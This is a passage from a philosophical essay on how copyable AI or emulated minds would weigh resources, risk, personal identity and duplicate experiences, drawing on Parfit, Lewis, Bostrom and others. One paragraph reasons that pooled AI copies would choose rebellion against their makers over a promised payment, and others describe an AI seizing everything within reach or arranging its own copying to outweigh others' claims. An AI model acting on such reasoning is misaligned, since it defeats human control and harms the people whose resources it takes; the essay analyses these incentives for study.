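These small numbers come from the exponential curve, and not every bounded goal has one. Suppose instead that n copies achieve V × n/(n + 100), which also levels off at V, but more slowly. The best number of copies is then √(100V/m) − 100, or 900 with the same V and m. Doubling V adds about 414 copies, and multiplying V by a billion raises the number to nearly 32 million. The best number of copies therefore depends much more on how quickly the benefit approaches its limit than on whether a limit exists.

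Assuming that copies succeed or fail independently is also generous. Copies with the same memories may all start with the same promising idea and fail in the same way, in which case the hundredth copy adds much less than the formula implies. A lineage that knows this would make fewer copies or give each one a different approach to try.

### Spending on certainty

Both formulas for the best number of copies work only if m is above zero, which means the resources have some other use or somebody charges for them. If an agent cares about nothing else and can take resources freely, m is effectively zero and there is no best number. Each further copy makes success slightly more likely, so the agent keeps making them.

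*Superintelligence 12*, from the same series as the commentary on Bostrom's book cited in the first section, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more by checking that there are really ten than by doing nothing. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried about an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources checking that it measured correctly. The reader thought that training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility was necessary to prevent this. It is not sufficient, though, because the thousandth check is still worth something, even if less than the first, and a single-minded agent will carry it out if doing so takes nothing it values.

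Diminishing utility does change how much the agent would have to be offered to stop. Suppose the example mind has $1 million and faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing all of it. It would accept $922 in complete safety instead, yet it would still take another $1 million if it could do so freely. An agent can therefore be satiated in the sense that it would trade away most of what it has for a little more safety, and still keep taking more. An outsider who can offer a lineage security should be able to get back almost everything it has gathered in exchange. If nobody makes such an offer and nothing else restrains it, a lineage with a low S may still gather everything within reach.

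A mind may also want protection from outcomes that are worse than having nothing. The curve has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, and S does not reflect outcomes below zero. Forethought gives the example of an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, with each red one cancelling out a blue one. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. At −2,000, u is 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, so a 1 in 100 million chance of that outcome is an expected loss of nearly 5, while going from nothing to everything gains only 1. A lineage that fears such outcomes might thus give up far more for protection than its satiation level suggests.

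Forethought answers that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. During a catastrophe, another 394 blue paperclips would multiply the loss by e^(−3.94), a 98% reduction. The AI would therefore prefer a good chance of a modest payment it could spend during a catastrophe to a slightly smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe. This works only if the payment would still be useful during the catastrophe, which it would not be if the AI's feared catastrophe were the destruction of everything it could buy.

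### Many copies facing independent gambles

Having copies can also make a cautious mind more willing to take risks. In the first section, a mind whose satisfaction was the square root of its money preferred $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose three copies of it each face that choice, their gambles are independent, and each copy cares about the total as if it were its own money. If they all play safe, they have $120, and the square root of 120 is 10.95. If they all gamble, they get $300, $200, $100 or nothing, with chances of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The average square root is then 11.22, so all three would prefer that everyone gamble, even though a single mind without copies would take the $40.

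With more copies, good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A thousand gambles will almost surely average close to $50 each, and even a timid mind prefers that to $40 each. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson extends this to a general argument about moral choices, starting from evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence for. In a large universe, many agents probably reason much as you do, so your decision to gamble is evidence that they will gamble too. Since distant benefits matter morally as much as nearby ones, you should choose as if you were choosing for all of them. If there are enough such agents, many risk-averse people should choose as a risk-neutral person would.

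Copies of one mind fit this argument better than strangers do, because at first they are almost certain to choose alike. They could also agree on a policy, without relying on any theory about evidence. But the argument applies only if they care about the total. A copy with c = 0 gains nothing from the others' good luck and should keep choosing the safe option.

The number of copies needed depends on the curve. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. With a square-root curve, the gamble becomes preferable only after more than 2,540 repetitions, and with a logarithmic curve it takes at least 5,060. With an exponential curve like the example mind's, no finite number is enough.

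The reason is that exponentials turn sums into products. The example mind wants to minimize the average of e^(−0.01w). A guaranteed $40 gives e^(−0.4), or 0.670. An even chance of $100 or nothing gives (e^(−1) + 1)/2, or 0.684, which is slightly worse. If n copies pool their independent gambles, the two figures become 0.670^n and 0.684^n, and the first is smaller for every n. Each gamble is worth $38 to this mind, however many others there are. Wilkinson credits the result to the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1963. The result is one of Forethought's reasons for recommending this curve, because an AI with a different kind of risk aversion might notice that it has many copies and conclude that it no longer needs to be cautious.

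If infinitely many agents choose alike, even a cautious agent with this curve has no reason to refuse the gamble, because on a plausible way of comparing infinite totals, it is certain to turn out better overall. If the agent only suspects that the number is infinite, it can still refuse if its curve is bounded, but Wilkinson thinks the attitude this requires would lead to bizarre choices elsewhere. The example mind already makes such choices, since it would turn down a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of $394.

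A more practical difference between one copy and many arises when the copies' rebellions are independent but the payments they hope for are not. Suppose two copies that pool each have a separate 50% chance of seizing everything, and one success would be enough for both. Together they have a 75% chance, and ten copies would have a 99.9% chance. But their makers will either keep their promise to both copies or break it to both, and the copies are 51% confident that it will be kept. Cooperation is then worth at most 0.51 to them, whatever the makers offer, compared with 0.75 for rebelling, so they will rebel. Real attempts would seldom be so independent, because copies share the same weaknesses and one failure would put the guards on alert. Still, when the formula for the $394 offer is applied to copies that pool, R should be the chance that any of them succeeds, which may be much higher than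 the chance for one.

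## How theories of personal identity change the count

In the sums so far, every running copy counts as a separate claimant, but some philosophers would count differently. On one view a thousand copies are a single person, and on another a mind that will later split is already many people. Applying each of the main theories to the same self-regarding, bounded goal helps show how much this matters.

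Suppose an emulation wants a good dinner every evening and has no use for a second. On Monday it runs on one machine. Overnight its employer copies it, and on Tuesday a thousand copies are running, one on the old machine and 999 on new ones. The table shows how many persons there are each evening.

| View | What makes someone the same person over time | Persons on Monday | Persons on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
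| Bodily continuity | Having the same body, or enough of the same brain | 1 | 1,000 |
| Closest continuer | Being the best continuation of the earlier person | 1 | 1,000 |
| Parfit's view | Psychological links that do not branch, though identity is not what matters | 1 | 1,000 |
| Multiple occupancy | Belonging to one chain of linked moments, which can share moments with other chains | 1,000 | 1,000 |
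| Stage view | Strictly nothing, because a person is a single moment linked to others | 1 | 1,000 |
| Pattern view | Having the same memories and character, wherever they run | 1 | 1 |

The number of dinners varies much less. Monday requires one dinner on all six views, and Tuesday requires a thousand on every view except the pattern view, which leaves the number in doubt. But the theories affect who can claim an old promise, how heavily a claim weighs against other people's, and what a mind wants for copies that do not exist yet.

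### Bodies and closest continuers

Perhaps the simplest view is that a person goes wherever their body goes. In the version Parfit considered best, as the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli describes it, a person survives only if enough of the same functioning brain continues to exist in a form that does not branch. If we let a machine stand in for the brain, the copy on the old machine is Monday's emulation. A replica has no body part in common with the original, so the other 999 are new people who seem to remember Monday, and each of them wants just as much as the original does.

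The main difficulty is that bodies can divide too. The essay *Bodily Identity* points out that division is better than death for anyone who cares about bodily survival, even though no single later body is the original. The problem is worse for software, because if an operator moves half of a running program to new chips and leaves the other half in place, it is hard to say which machine is the old one.

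Robert Nozick proposed a different rule in 1981. A person tomorrow is you if they grow out of you as you are today, closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. If three members keep meeting in Istanbul and the rest are dead, those three are the Circle. If nine others have been meeting in America, those nine are the Circle instead. With copies, the answer depends on what counts as closeness. If staying on the same machine counts, the copy that stays there is Monday's emulation. If only the mind counts, all thousand copies tie, and none of them is Monday's emulation. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, accordingly describes Nozick's view as denying that persons can split, though it allows that human beings can.

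Nozick's rule makes a person's survival depend on events elsewhere. If 999 of the machines fail to start, the one remaining copy is Monday's emulation, but if a second copy starts in another city, the first may not be. Slors accepts this dependence and argues that the theory is meant to solve a problem that theories without such dependence cannot solve. Whether or not the dependence is acceptable, starting copy 8 does not make copy 7 less hungry.

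The rule does affect promises. Suppose the employer promised Monday's emulation a dinner every evening for as long as it lived. If identity follows the machine, the employer owes one dinner on Tuesday. If it follows the closest continuer and all the copies tie, the emulation that received the promise no longer exists, and the employer may owe nothing. But a thousand copies remember the promise and expect their dinner, so what the employer owes can be a thousand times less than what the copies want.

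### Parfit: what matters can branch

Derek Parfit thought the question of who is identical with whom had distracted from a more important one. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) begins with a case David Wiggins invented, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have the man's character and seem to remember his life.

Parfit considered three descriptions of what happens to the man and objected to each. The first is that he does not survive. But people have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would survive if only one of the transplants worked, and Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second is that he survives as just one of the two resulting people. But the halves of his brain are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one person and not the other. The third is that he survives as both. But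 the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognize each other if they met, and Parfit thought it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

Parfit's solution was to stop asking about identity. The man's relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and only the fact that there are two of them stops us from calling it identity. Parfit compared someone who regards division as death to someone who regards it as death to take a drug that would double his years of life. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time.

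The relation that matters, which philosophers usually call relation R, has two parts. Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links, each strong enough. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one earlier person and many different later people.

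On this view, as on the previous two, there are a thousand persons on Tuesday who want a thousand dinners. But this view changes what the emulation has reason to want on Monday. It has the same relation to each of Tuesday's copies as it would ordinarily have to itself a day later, so if it usually provides for its own next dinner, it has the same reason to provide for all of theirs. On Monday it therefore wants one dinner for that night and a thousand for the next, and if it negotiates Tuesday's pay that day, it should ask for far more than it would need to feed only itself.

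This concern doesn't carry over to the copies' relations with one another. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* explain that, after a division in two, each later stage is R-related to the shared past but not to the other later stage. For example, copy 7 remembers Monday but not copy 8's Tuesday. So a mind can give its future copies a caring weight of 1 when it plans, and each copy can then give the others a weight of 0. Similarly, the egoist in the earlier example hoped that its future copy would be generous and then, as that copy, took the pleasure for itself.

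Unlike identity, connectedness also comes in degrees. In his 1976 reply to Lewis, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit argued that it cannot be irrational to care less about one's more distant future if fewer of one's present hopes, plans and loves will survive into it. A mind that agrees may care fully about its copies' meals next week and much less about their meals in fifty years.

Many people find it hard to accept that a future in which nobody will be them could be as good as surviving. Parfit thought this reaction treats identity as a further fact, beyond the psychological and physical links, that is missing when there are two successors. He took more seriously Michael Woods's objection that multiplication may be unwelcome because it brings too much and so threatens a person's integrity. Parfit thought this might justify regarding division as not quite as good as ordinary survival.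 He compared it to being married twice, which may not be quite as good as being married once but is not the same as staying single. An emulation that felt as Woods did might ask its employer to make fewer copies, but each copy that was made would still have its own wants to satisfy.

### Lewis: a thousand persons and one dinner

David Lewis wanted to keep both Parfit's view that relation R is what matters and the common-sense view that identity is. He thought of a life as made up of *person-stages*, each of which is a person at one moment. A person is a chain of stages that are all R-related to one another, and the chain must be complete, so that no further stage could join it. When a mind splits in two, there are two complete chains that share every stage from before the split, so on this account there were two people all along. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two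 roads that share a stretch and then fork. On this view, called *multiple occupancy*, a thousand persons share Monday's single emulation.

These thousand persons share a body, a dinner and every thought. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis argued that a shared stage cannot want one thing on behalf of one person and something else on behalf of another. It cannot wish "let me survive" for only one of them, so its wish has to be plural, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive").

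A wish for dinner is ambiguous in the same way. On Monday the emulation may wish that at least one of its persons will dine on Tuesday, which takes one dinner, or that all of them will, which takes a thousand. If it doesn't know that its employer is about to copy it, it will wish "let me have dinner tomorrow", and "me" will not refer to any one of the thousand. Lewis thought that such a wish rests on a false assumption and cannot be satisfied as it stands. In the case of survival, he concluded that people must also have the weak plural wish (that at least one of the persons survives), even if they have never thought about splitting.

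Lewis argued for preferring the weak desire by imagining that one of the two people dies soon after the split and the other lives for many years. Before the split they had exactly the same desire. The one who lives on clearly has what matters in survival, but only the weak desire is satisfied. Lewis also used an example from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*, in which a company offers a form of insurance. It records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. If that would more or less satisfy your desire to survive, your desire is mainly the weak one.

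Treating a want as satisfied once at least one copy has what it wants works better for survival than for food. A backup is reassuring because people mostly want one life to continue and don't particularly want several. But an emulation that expects a thousand copies of itself to be hungry may well want dinner for all of them. If someone asks a mind, before it is copied, what it will need afterwards, the question should make clear whether "you" means at least one copy or every copy.

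Parfit objected to Lewis's account that when one of the two dies early, the other's long life may be linked to their shared past, but it is still somebody else's life. In *All the World's a Stage*, Sider (1996) made the objection more vivid by imagining that he will split into Fred, who is tortured, and Ed, who lies in the sun in Hawaii. If what matters to Ed before the split includes everything linked to the shared stage, Ed ought to fear a torture that will never happen to him. Lewis could answer that before the split Ed cannot want anything for himself alone. But Sider pointed out that a man in a coma cannot want anything either, yet it is bad for him if he will be tortured when he recovers.

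Sider also thought it preposterous that a man sitting alone in his room could be two people. If each weighs 150 pounds, why don't they weigh 300 pounds together? Lewis's answer is that they overlap, so there is only one stage to weigh. This also explains why they need only one dinner. Parfit found the count strange because it depends entirely on what happens later. He compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Noonan's *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (2023) defends multiple occupancy against Jacob Ross's claim that division cannot be reconciled with ordinary moral thinking.

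### The pie and the hundred future people

Adding up well-being person by person has odd consequences under multiple occupancy. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) combined multiple occupancy with the moral view that people should maximize total or average well-being, and assumed that this means the well-being of persons rather than stages.

In their main example, six diners are about to share a cherry pie. The first slice, a sixth of the pie, brings a diner 32 units of enjoyment, the second brings 16, the third 8, and so on. With k slices a diner therefore has

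64 × (1 − 2^(−k))

units. The whole pie brings 63, and no amount of pie can bring more than 64. If there are six people at the table, equal slices are clearly best, because they produce 192 units in total, while giving the whole pie to one diner produces only 63.

Then one of the six diners announces that they will split into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right, all hundred are already at the table and each enjoys whatever that diner eats, so there are 105 people to count. Equal slices give each person 32 units of enjoyment, or 3,360 in total. If the diner who will split eats the whole pie, a hundred people get 63 units each and the other five get none. The total is then 6,300, so the other five should apparently give that diner their slices.

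Averaging gives the same verdict, since the average is 32 with equal slices and 60 if one diner takes everything. Briggs and Nolan print 16 and 29.52, but these figures do not follow from the enjoyment they assign to the slices. Their 29.52 is the hundred people's total gain of 3,100 divided by all 105 people, which leaves out the 32 units each of the hundred would have had anyway and the other diners' loss.

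The best division gives the diner all six slices with as few as 33 future selves, not just with a hundred, because each slice still does more good on that diner's plate than on anyone else's. With ten, the best division gives the diner four slices and gives one each to two of the other five diners.

Briggs and Nolan took the phrase "utility monster" from Nozick, who imagined a creature that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. The diner in their example differs because none of the hundred enjoys pie more than an ordinary person does, and the claim to the pie is strong only because so many people share it. The claim doesn't depend on their lives after the split, since they may have digested and forgotten the pie by then.

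Overlap multiplies the weight of the claim but not the amount of pie needed to satisfy it. Seven slices bring a diner to 99% of the maximum, so until the split S is seven slices, whether the diner is one person or a hundred. After the split, the hundred have separate mouths, and bringing them all to 99% takes 700 slices, or almost 117 pies. Someone who orders 117 pies for tonight because a hundred persons are at the table has therefore ordered far too many, while seven slices would be far too few for the week after the split, even though there is only one mouth now.

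The extra weight is still a practical worry for anyone who divides goods by counting persons, because a software mind could acquire it very easily. If it arranged for its employer to copy it later, its claim would immediately outweigh everyone else's.

The same way of counting can also seem to create a duty to split people who would be worse off for it. In another of Briggs and Nolan's cases, a dying patient has a week to live, and the hospital has a machine that divides people but leaves the resulting people in chronic pain. Suppose the patient's life is worth 100 units and an ordinary last week would add nothing. If the machine produces two people and the pain reduces the value of each life by 49 units, each life is worth 51 and the total is 102. The good years count twice because both people lived them. Splitting both again might produce four lives worth 26 each, for a total of 104. The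 total keeps rising, although everyone would have been better off if the doctor had not used the machine.

### Methuselah's many guests

Persons can overlap even without copying. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes at the ordinary human rate, so that after 137 years nothing remains of his earlier memories, ambitions and character. If stages more than 137 years apart are not R-related, every 137-year stretch of his life is a separate person. The stage at his 300th birthday belongs to every stretch that begins between his 163rd and 300th birthdays. About 50,000 persons would share that stage if a new one began only once a day, and infinitely many share it if time is infinitely divisible.

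Briggs and Nolan show that when there are infinitely many people, it can be hard to judge whether even bringing a birthday cake makes things better. If these people all have good lives already, their total well-being is infinite with or without the cake. We can still say that bringing it is better, since it makes some of them happier and harms nobody. But suppose the cake gives 10 units of pleasure in the evening and causes 20 units of discomfort from indigestion the next morning. Some guests stop existing during the night and have only the pleasure, while others start existing after the party and have only the indigestion. The cake is then good for some and bad for others, and the usual methods for comparing infinite totals fail because there are too many guests to put in a numbered list.

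Averages are a little more promising, because one can average over infinitely many people if there is a way to measure each group's share of the population. But if a population contains infinitely many Methuselahs, the share made up by Bill and Ted, who are one person each and live for seventy years, is zero. Sending them to toil in a mine for years would therefore raise the average if it got Methuselah a diamond that pleased him slightly. Ruling out people like Methuselah does not remove the problem. Briggs and Nolan describe Anna, who splits after one minute, while her successors split after another half-minute, then a quarter, and so on, until there are infinitely many of them at the end of the second minute. On Lewis's account, all of these people were present in Anna before she first split.

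Yet none of this changes how much cake the party needs. All of Methuselah's guests share one stomach that evening, so one portion is enough for an infinite number of people. The number of persons is a very poor guide to demand when persons can overlap. Others have taken the case as a reason to reject Lewis's account altogether. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* argues that the account's result for long-lived bodies is implausible and that counting stages cannot save it.

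### Counting stages instead

Lewis restored the apparent count by counting two people as one at any time when they share a stage, just as someone giving directions might say "one road" where two roads run together. This is called counting by identity at a time. This method counts six people around the pie and one emulation at dinner on Monday.

Briggs and Nolan doubt that this helps a consequentialist, who aims to make the world better as a whole and not only at one moment. They find it more promising to stop counting persons and instead add up the well-being of person-stages over time. The pie then goes to six stages, and equal slices produce more total well-being, 192 against 63. In the hospital case, the good years count once and the two weeks of pain reduce the total from 100 to 2, so the doctor should leave the patient alone.

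The philosophers Michael Slote and David Velleman give a reason to resist this. A life that rises from a destitute childhood to a contented old age seems better than the same life in reverse, even though each stage in one has an equally happy stage in the other. Briggs and Nolan reply that we may be imagining the improving life as happier at each stage without noticing, or that the well-being of a stage may depend partly on the stages linked to it. But the objection is about how good a life is as a whole, and does not affect how many people have a desire at a given time.

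Briggs and Nolan also consider other responses. One could hold that division destroys a person and replaces them with new ones, or accept that the diner deserves the pie. A defender of the second response might point out that Bentham and Mill also had to persuade a sceptical public that everyone counts. One might also say that our intuitions are unreliable in such strange cases, but that reply is weaker if overlap is common, as it would be on some versions of the theory. On one such version, if a man who regards teletransportation as death changes his mind shortly before stepping into the machine, two people step in and only one of them survives. Briggs and Nolan would not expect consequentialists to abandon their theory because of the pie, since anyone who has accepted ordinary utility monsters has already accepted something similar.

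Sider went further and identified persons with stages. When he is alone in his room, the room contains one stage and so one person. It is true that he was once a boy because an earlier stage, linked to his present one, was a boy. Before he splits into Fred and Ed, he can truly say "I will be Fred" and "I will be Ed", because he is linked to both, but he cannot truly say that he will be someone who is both at once. Monday's emulation therefore has the same reason to provide for all thousand dinners as it has on Parfit's view, and it can also truly say of each dinner that it will eat it.

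John Perry objected to the stage view in 1972, arguing that when I say something will happen to me, I mean me and not somebody who comes later. Sider replied that he himself now has the property of being about to undergo the event, even though a later stage is part of the explanation. He found another objection harder, which is that if each moment contains a new person, infinitely many people may have sat in his office during the last hour. He therefore allowed that when we count over a period of time, "person" usually means a whole chain of stages.

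The monthly dinner bill is a question of this kind, and counting whole chains gives the wrong answer. Suppose the employer makes the thousand copies just before the last evening of a thirty-day month. The emulation eats 29 dinners alone, and the copies eat 1,000 on the last evening, for a total of 1,029. On Lewis's view, all thousand persons exist throughout the month, so a dinner for each of them every evening would come to 30,000. Adding up the number of copies running each evening gives the right figure, whatever one takes a person to be.

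### One person in a thousand places

According to the pattern view, a person is an arrangement of memories and character that can exist in many places, as a poem exists in every printed copy. Burning one copy does not destroy the poem, and printing another does not create a second poem. The view is appealing for software minds because few people think that moving a program to another machine replaces it with a new program. If a mind survives such a move because its information does, it is natural to think that running the same information twice does not make two minds. On this view, Tuesday's thousand copies are one person until their different experiences make them different patterns.

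Parfit considered something similar for Wiggins's case, in which the man is still one person but has two bodies and a divided mind. He did not think this absurd. He imagined disconnecting the two halves of his brain near the end of a maths exam so that each could try a different way of solving the last problem. In each stream of thought, he would be unaware of the working in the other, and after reuniting the halves he would remember both. It seems right to say that one person did two calculations. But if the halves lived apart permanently and developed differently, there would be less and less point in calling them one person. Parfit also described a duel between the two people who result from a division, which raises the question of whether one shooting the other would be murder or suicide. He used the duel against the suggestion that together they make up the original man, but it is just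 as awkward for the pattern view.

Even if the pattern view is right, one dinner may not be enough. Parfit's student does not know in one stream what he is working out in the other, and a dinner in one place does nothing for the hunger in another. The person would be fed in one place and hungry in 999, much as someone can have one warm hand and one cold one. Sider's discussion of roads includes a helpful comparison. Jane asks how many roads she has to cross to reach a barn, and the answer is three. Unknown to anyone, the three join up miles away, so that strictly speaking she crosses one road three times. "Three" was still the answer she needed, and a cook for the copies needs the same kind of answer. (Whether a thousand identical dinners would be a thousand satisfactions or one satisfaction a thousand times over is a separate question, which the next section discusses.)

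The choice of theory does not change how much is needed to satisfy a shared-outcome goal. If the emulation wants a theorem proved instead of a dinner, one proof is enough on both Monday and Tuesday, whether there is one person, a thousand, or infinitely many, as in the Methuselah case. Someone who adds up well-being by persons might think the proof is more urgent when more people want it, but would not need a second one.

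An emulation's beliefs about identity can affect its demand even if they are false, as with the reward-seeking AIs that took a wider view of themselves. An emulation with 1,000 copies might be convinced that it is the pattern they share. It might then want only one copy to eat dinner, and the other 999 might be content to know that the dinner was good. Another emulation with the same belief might want every copy to be well fed.

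## Whether an exact duplicate's satisfaction counts again

Copies usually begin to differ as soon as they see and hear different things. But suppose the emulation in the dinner example is a deterministic program, so the same inputs always produce the same behavior, and its employer runs it on a thousand machines. Each machine simulates the same dining room and the same soup. All thousand copies then go through exactly the same states, and none of them can tell which machine it is on. Either there are a thousand pleasant dinners, or there is one running in a thousand places.

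Engineers could probably keep exact copies of a mind synchronized. In the online discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, one participant worried that lost network packets and memory errors would soon make two copies diverge. Another replied that simulated time does not have to follow the hardware's clock, that both copies can pause while one recovers from an error, and that the multiplayer game StarCraft already keeps distant computers synchronized.

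### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) named the two possibilities. According to *duplication*, two brains in the same conscious state have two separate experiences that feel exactly alike. According to *unification*, there is only one experience, and the second brain is a redundant basis for it.

Bostrom distinguishes this question from the question of personal identity. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at the same time, or two persons might literally share a single experience, so counting persons does not tell us how many experiences there are.

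He argues for duplication mainly from what would follow if it were false. On unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and neither would torturing somebody if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe is quite likely infinite, and if so, chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so if unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

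If identical experiences merge, we also lose our usual reason to trust measurements. Scientists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvins. In an infinite universe, a few deceived observers will read 3.1 instead, but we can trust our own reading because such observers should be much rarer than accurate ones. With merging, each possible experience exists exactly once, so readings of 3.1 are no rarer than readings of 2.7. Merging also implies that your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that another brain was in millions of years ago.

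Bostrom allows that a defender of unification might avoid these results in some other way, but he expects it to be less natural. For example, one could say that only nearby duplicates merge, though it is hard to see why distance should matter.

### Exchanging two brains piece by piece

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends unification with a thought experiment. Two identical brains, one of them yours, lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive identical stimulation. A scientist exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that neither brain's activity changes. You seem to stay where you are. The same seems true after the second, third and fourth exchanges, but by then all your original brain matter is at the other end of the table. If the scientist had instead picked up the two brains and switched them, we would say that you had moved.

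Zuboff finds it implausible that the history of the exchange could make this difference, and concludes that a single experience was occurring in both brains all along. He compares an experience to the novel *Huckleberry Finn*, which is similar to the pattern view's comparison of a person to a poem.

Bostrom replies that the puzzle is about where you are, and that duplication does not depend on the answer. At every moment, the brain at each end of the table has an experience, so there are two experiences whether the brains have changed places or only exchanged their matter. This seems right. The thought experiment makes it doubtful that a subject always has a definite location, but we can give up that assumption and still count two experiences.

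If Zuboff is right about unification, the employer could save resources by switching off 999 machines without reducing the amount of enjoyment. But it could not feed one copy and leave the other 999 hungry, because the hungry copies would no longer be duplicates of the one that ate.

Zuboff later concluded that all conscious beings are the same person, because every experience has the same quality of being "mine". On this view, self-interest should extend to all of them. A mind that accepted only his first conclusion might see no point in running duplicates of itself, but one that also accepted the second might want comfort for every conscious creature, which would take far more resources than a thousand dinners.

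### Fractions of an experience

If duplicating a brain adds an experience, the second experience should begin at some point. Bostrom imagines a computer built from copper wires and running a conscious mind. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves far apart, leaving two computers. Pulling the halves apart doesn't change how they work, so the insulation must be what turns one computer into two. Before it was inserted, current could flow around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. Afterwards, each half would respond independently if it received different inputs.

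*Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* remarks that running a person on transistors twice the normal size seems no better for that person than using ordinary ones. On Bostrom's account, a large transistor is two halves with no insulation between them. But the person might still wonder why adding insulation between the halves should make their life worth twice as much to them.

The insulation can also be incomplete. If someone insulates one component after another, no experience is duplicated at first, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. Once the insulated part is large enough to produce an experience by itself, that fragment of the whole experience occurs twice. For example, the taste of the soup might occur twice and the sight of the dining room once.

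In the other case, the sheet runs through the whole computer but lets signals across at random. No part is more separate than any other, so no particular fragment exists twice. Bostrom considers whether there might then be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

The same puzzle arises with a single computer whose parts are unreliable. Suppose that each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time, and by luck a whole run of the program comes out right. The run would produce an experience if the gates were perfectly reliable, but if their outputs were purely random, it would only look by coincidence as if it did. Any cutoff in reliability at which the experience suddenly vanishes would be arbitrary, so Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly with reliability, perhaps to 0.85 of an experience.

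The experience stays equally intense as this happens. A pain of quantity 0.3 feels exactly like a pain of quantity 1, and there is less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are. One could say instead that the number of experiences is indeterminate. Bostrom would then treat fractions as a more precise version of our ordinary concept.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, finds that counting minds is difficult even without copies, because minds have no sharp boundaries. Your body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of your forehead is a slightly different system from your body alone, but it would be absurd to count both in full. One of his suggestions, which he finds only somewhat promising, is to weight each possible system by how closely it matches a template for some kind of experience and add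 up the weights. If either he or Bostrom is right about fractions, the number of runs in an estimate of demand need not be a whole number.

### A hundred identical simulations

The number of experiences does not determine how many of them a mind wants. *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* asks whether you should prefer two identical hundred-year simulations of yourself to one. A participant who accepted Bostrom's argument answered that there would be two experiences, but that this would be better for you only if you value the second.

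In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), Wei Dai tests this preference with a hypothetical case. You learn that you live in one of 100 identical simulations running in perfect sync, and that the organization maintaining them is nearly out of money. It can either shut down 99 and keep one (option A), or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all (option B). On average, one simulation survives either way.

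Dai preferred A and guessed that most people would. He felt that losing some copies matters little as long as one lives on. He called this intuition "identical copy immortality" and pointed out that it conflicts with utilitarianism, which normally adds up everyone's well-being at full value. He did not know how to resolve the conflict.

One reply was that the preference for A is self-interested and so does not conflict with a theory of impartial morality. That may help utilitarians, but it leaves open what a self-interested mind wants for its duplicates. Another reply was that the preference reflects risk aversion, but someone who is risk-averse about simulations still has to explain why the hundredth simulation is worth less than the first.

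A defender of B thought it nobler for all the copies to gamble together than for each to hope secretly to be the survivor. But another comment observed that each copy has a 1% chance of surviving under either option. A copy that cares only about its own run should therefore be indifferent, and even a slight wish that some copy survive would make A better.

A preference for A is therefore weak evidence that duplicates are worth little. Suppose a mind assigns value a to there being at least one run, and a further value b to every run. Option A is then worth a + b, while B is worth 0.01 × (a + 100b), or 0.01a + b. The mind prefers A if a is above zero, however large b is. Each additional run would still add b, no matter how many there were already.

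One commenter changed the case so that somebody else was certain to keep 50 more copies running. The commenter then found it reasonable to be indifferent between A and B, but still preferred either to switching off all 100 simulations and spending the money on a good time. These judgments fit the same formula. A and B are now both worth a + 51b, while switching off all 100 is worth a + 50b plus the value of the good time. If further runs were worth nothing, there would be no reason to keep any of the 100. These are only a few people's reactions to a situation nobody has faced, but they suggest that someone can be drawn to Dai's intuition and still want more duplicates.

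Another commenter, by contrast, argued against adding up the copies' satisfaction. Suppose an AI can pay 10 units of value to see a film that is worth 100 to it, or pay 1,000 to have the cinema make 10,000 copies of the AI, show them all the film and merge them again. If every viewing counts in full, the second offer is worth a million units, far more than it costs. The commenter thought that a sane AI would decline it, and proposed that a mind about to be copied should care about the average of what its copies will experience. The second offer is then worth only 100 units and still costs 1,000. For exact duplicates, this rule leads to the same choices as unification, but it is compatible with there being 10,000 experiences.

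### How many runs are enough

Suppose a mind wants its kind of life to be lived, and values the first run of that life at 1 if the run goes as well as possible. The table gives the combined value of all the runs under four ways of counting further identical runs.

| What each further run adds | 2 runs | 10 runs | 1,000 runs | Most it can ever be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
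| Half as much as the run before | 1.5 | 1.998 | Almost 2 | 2 |
| 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on | 1.5 | 2.93 | 7.49 | No limit |
| As much as the first | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

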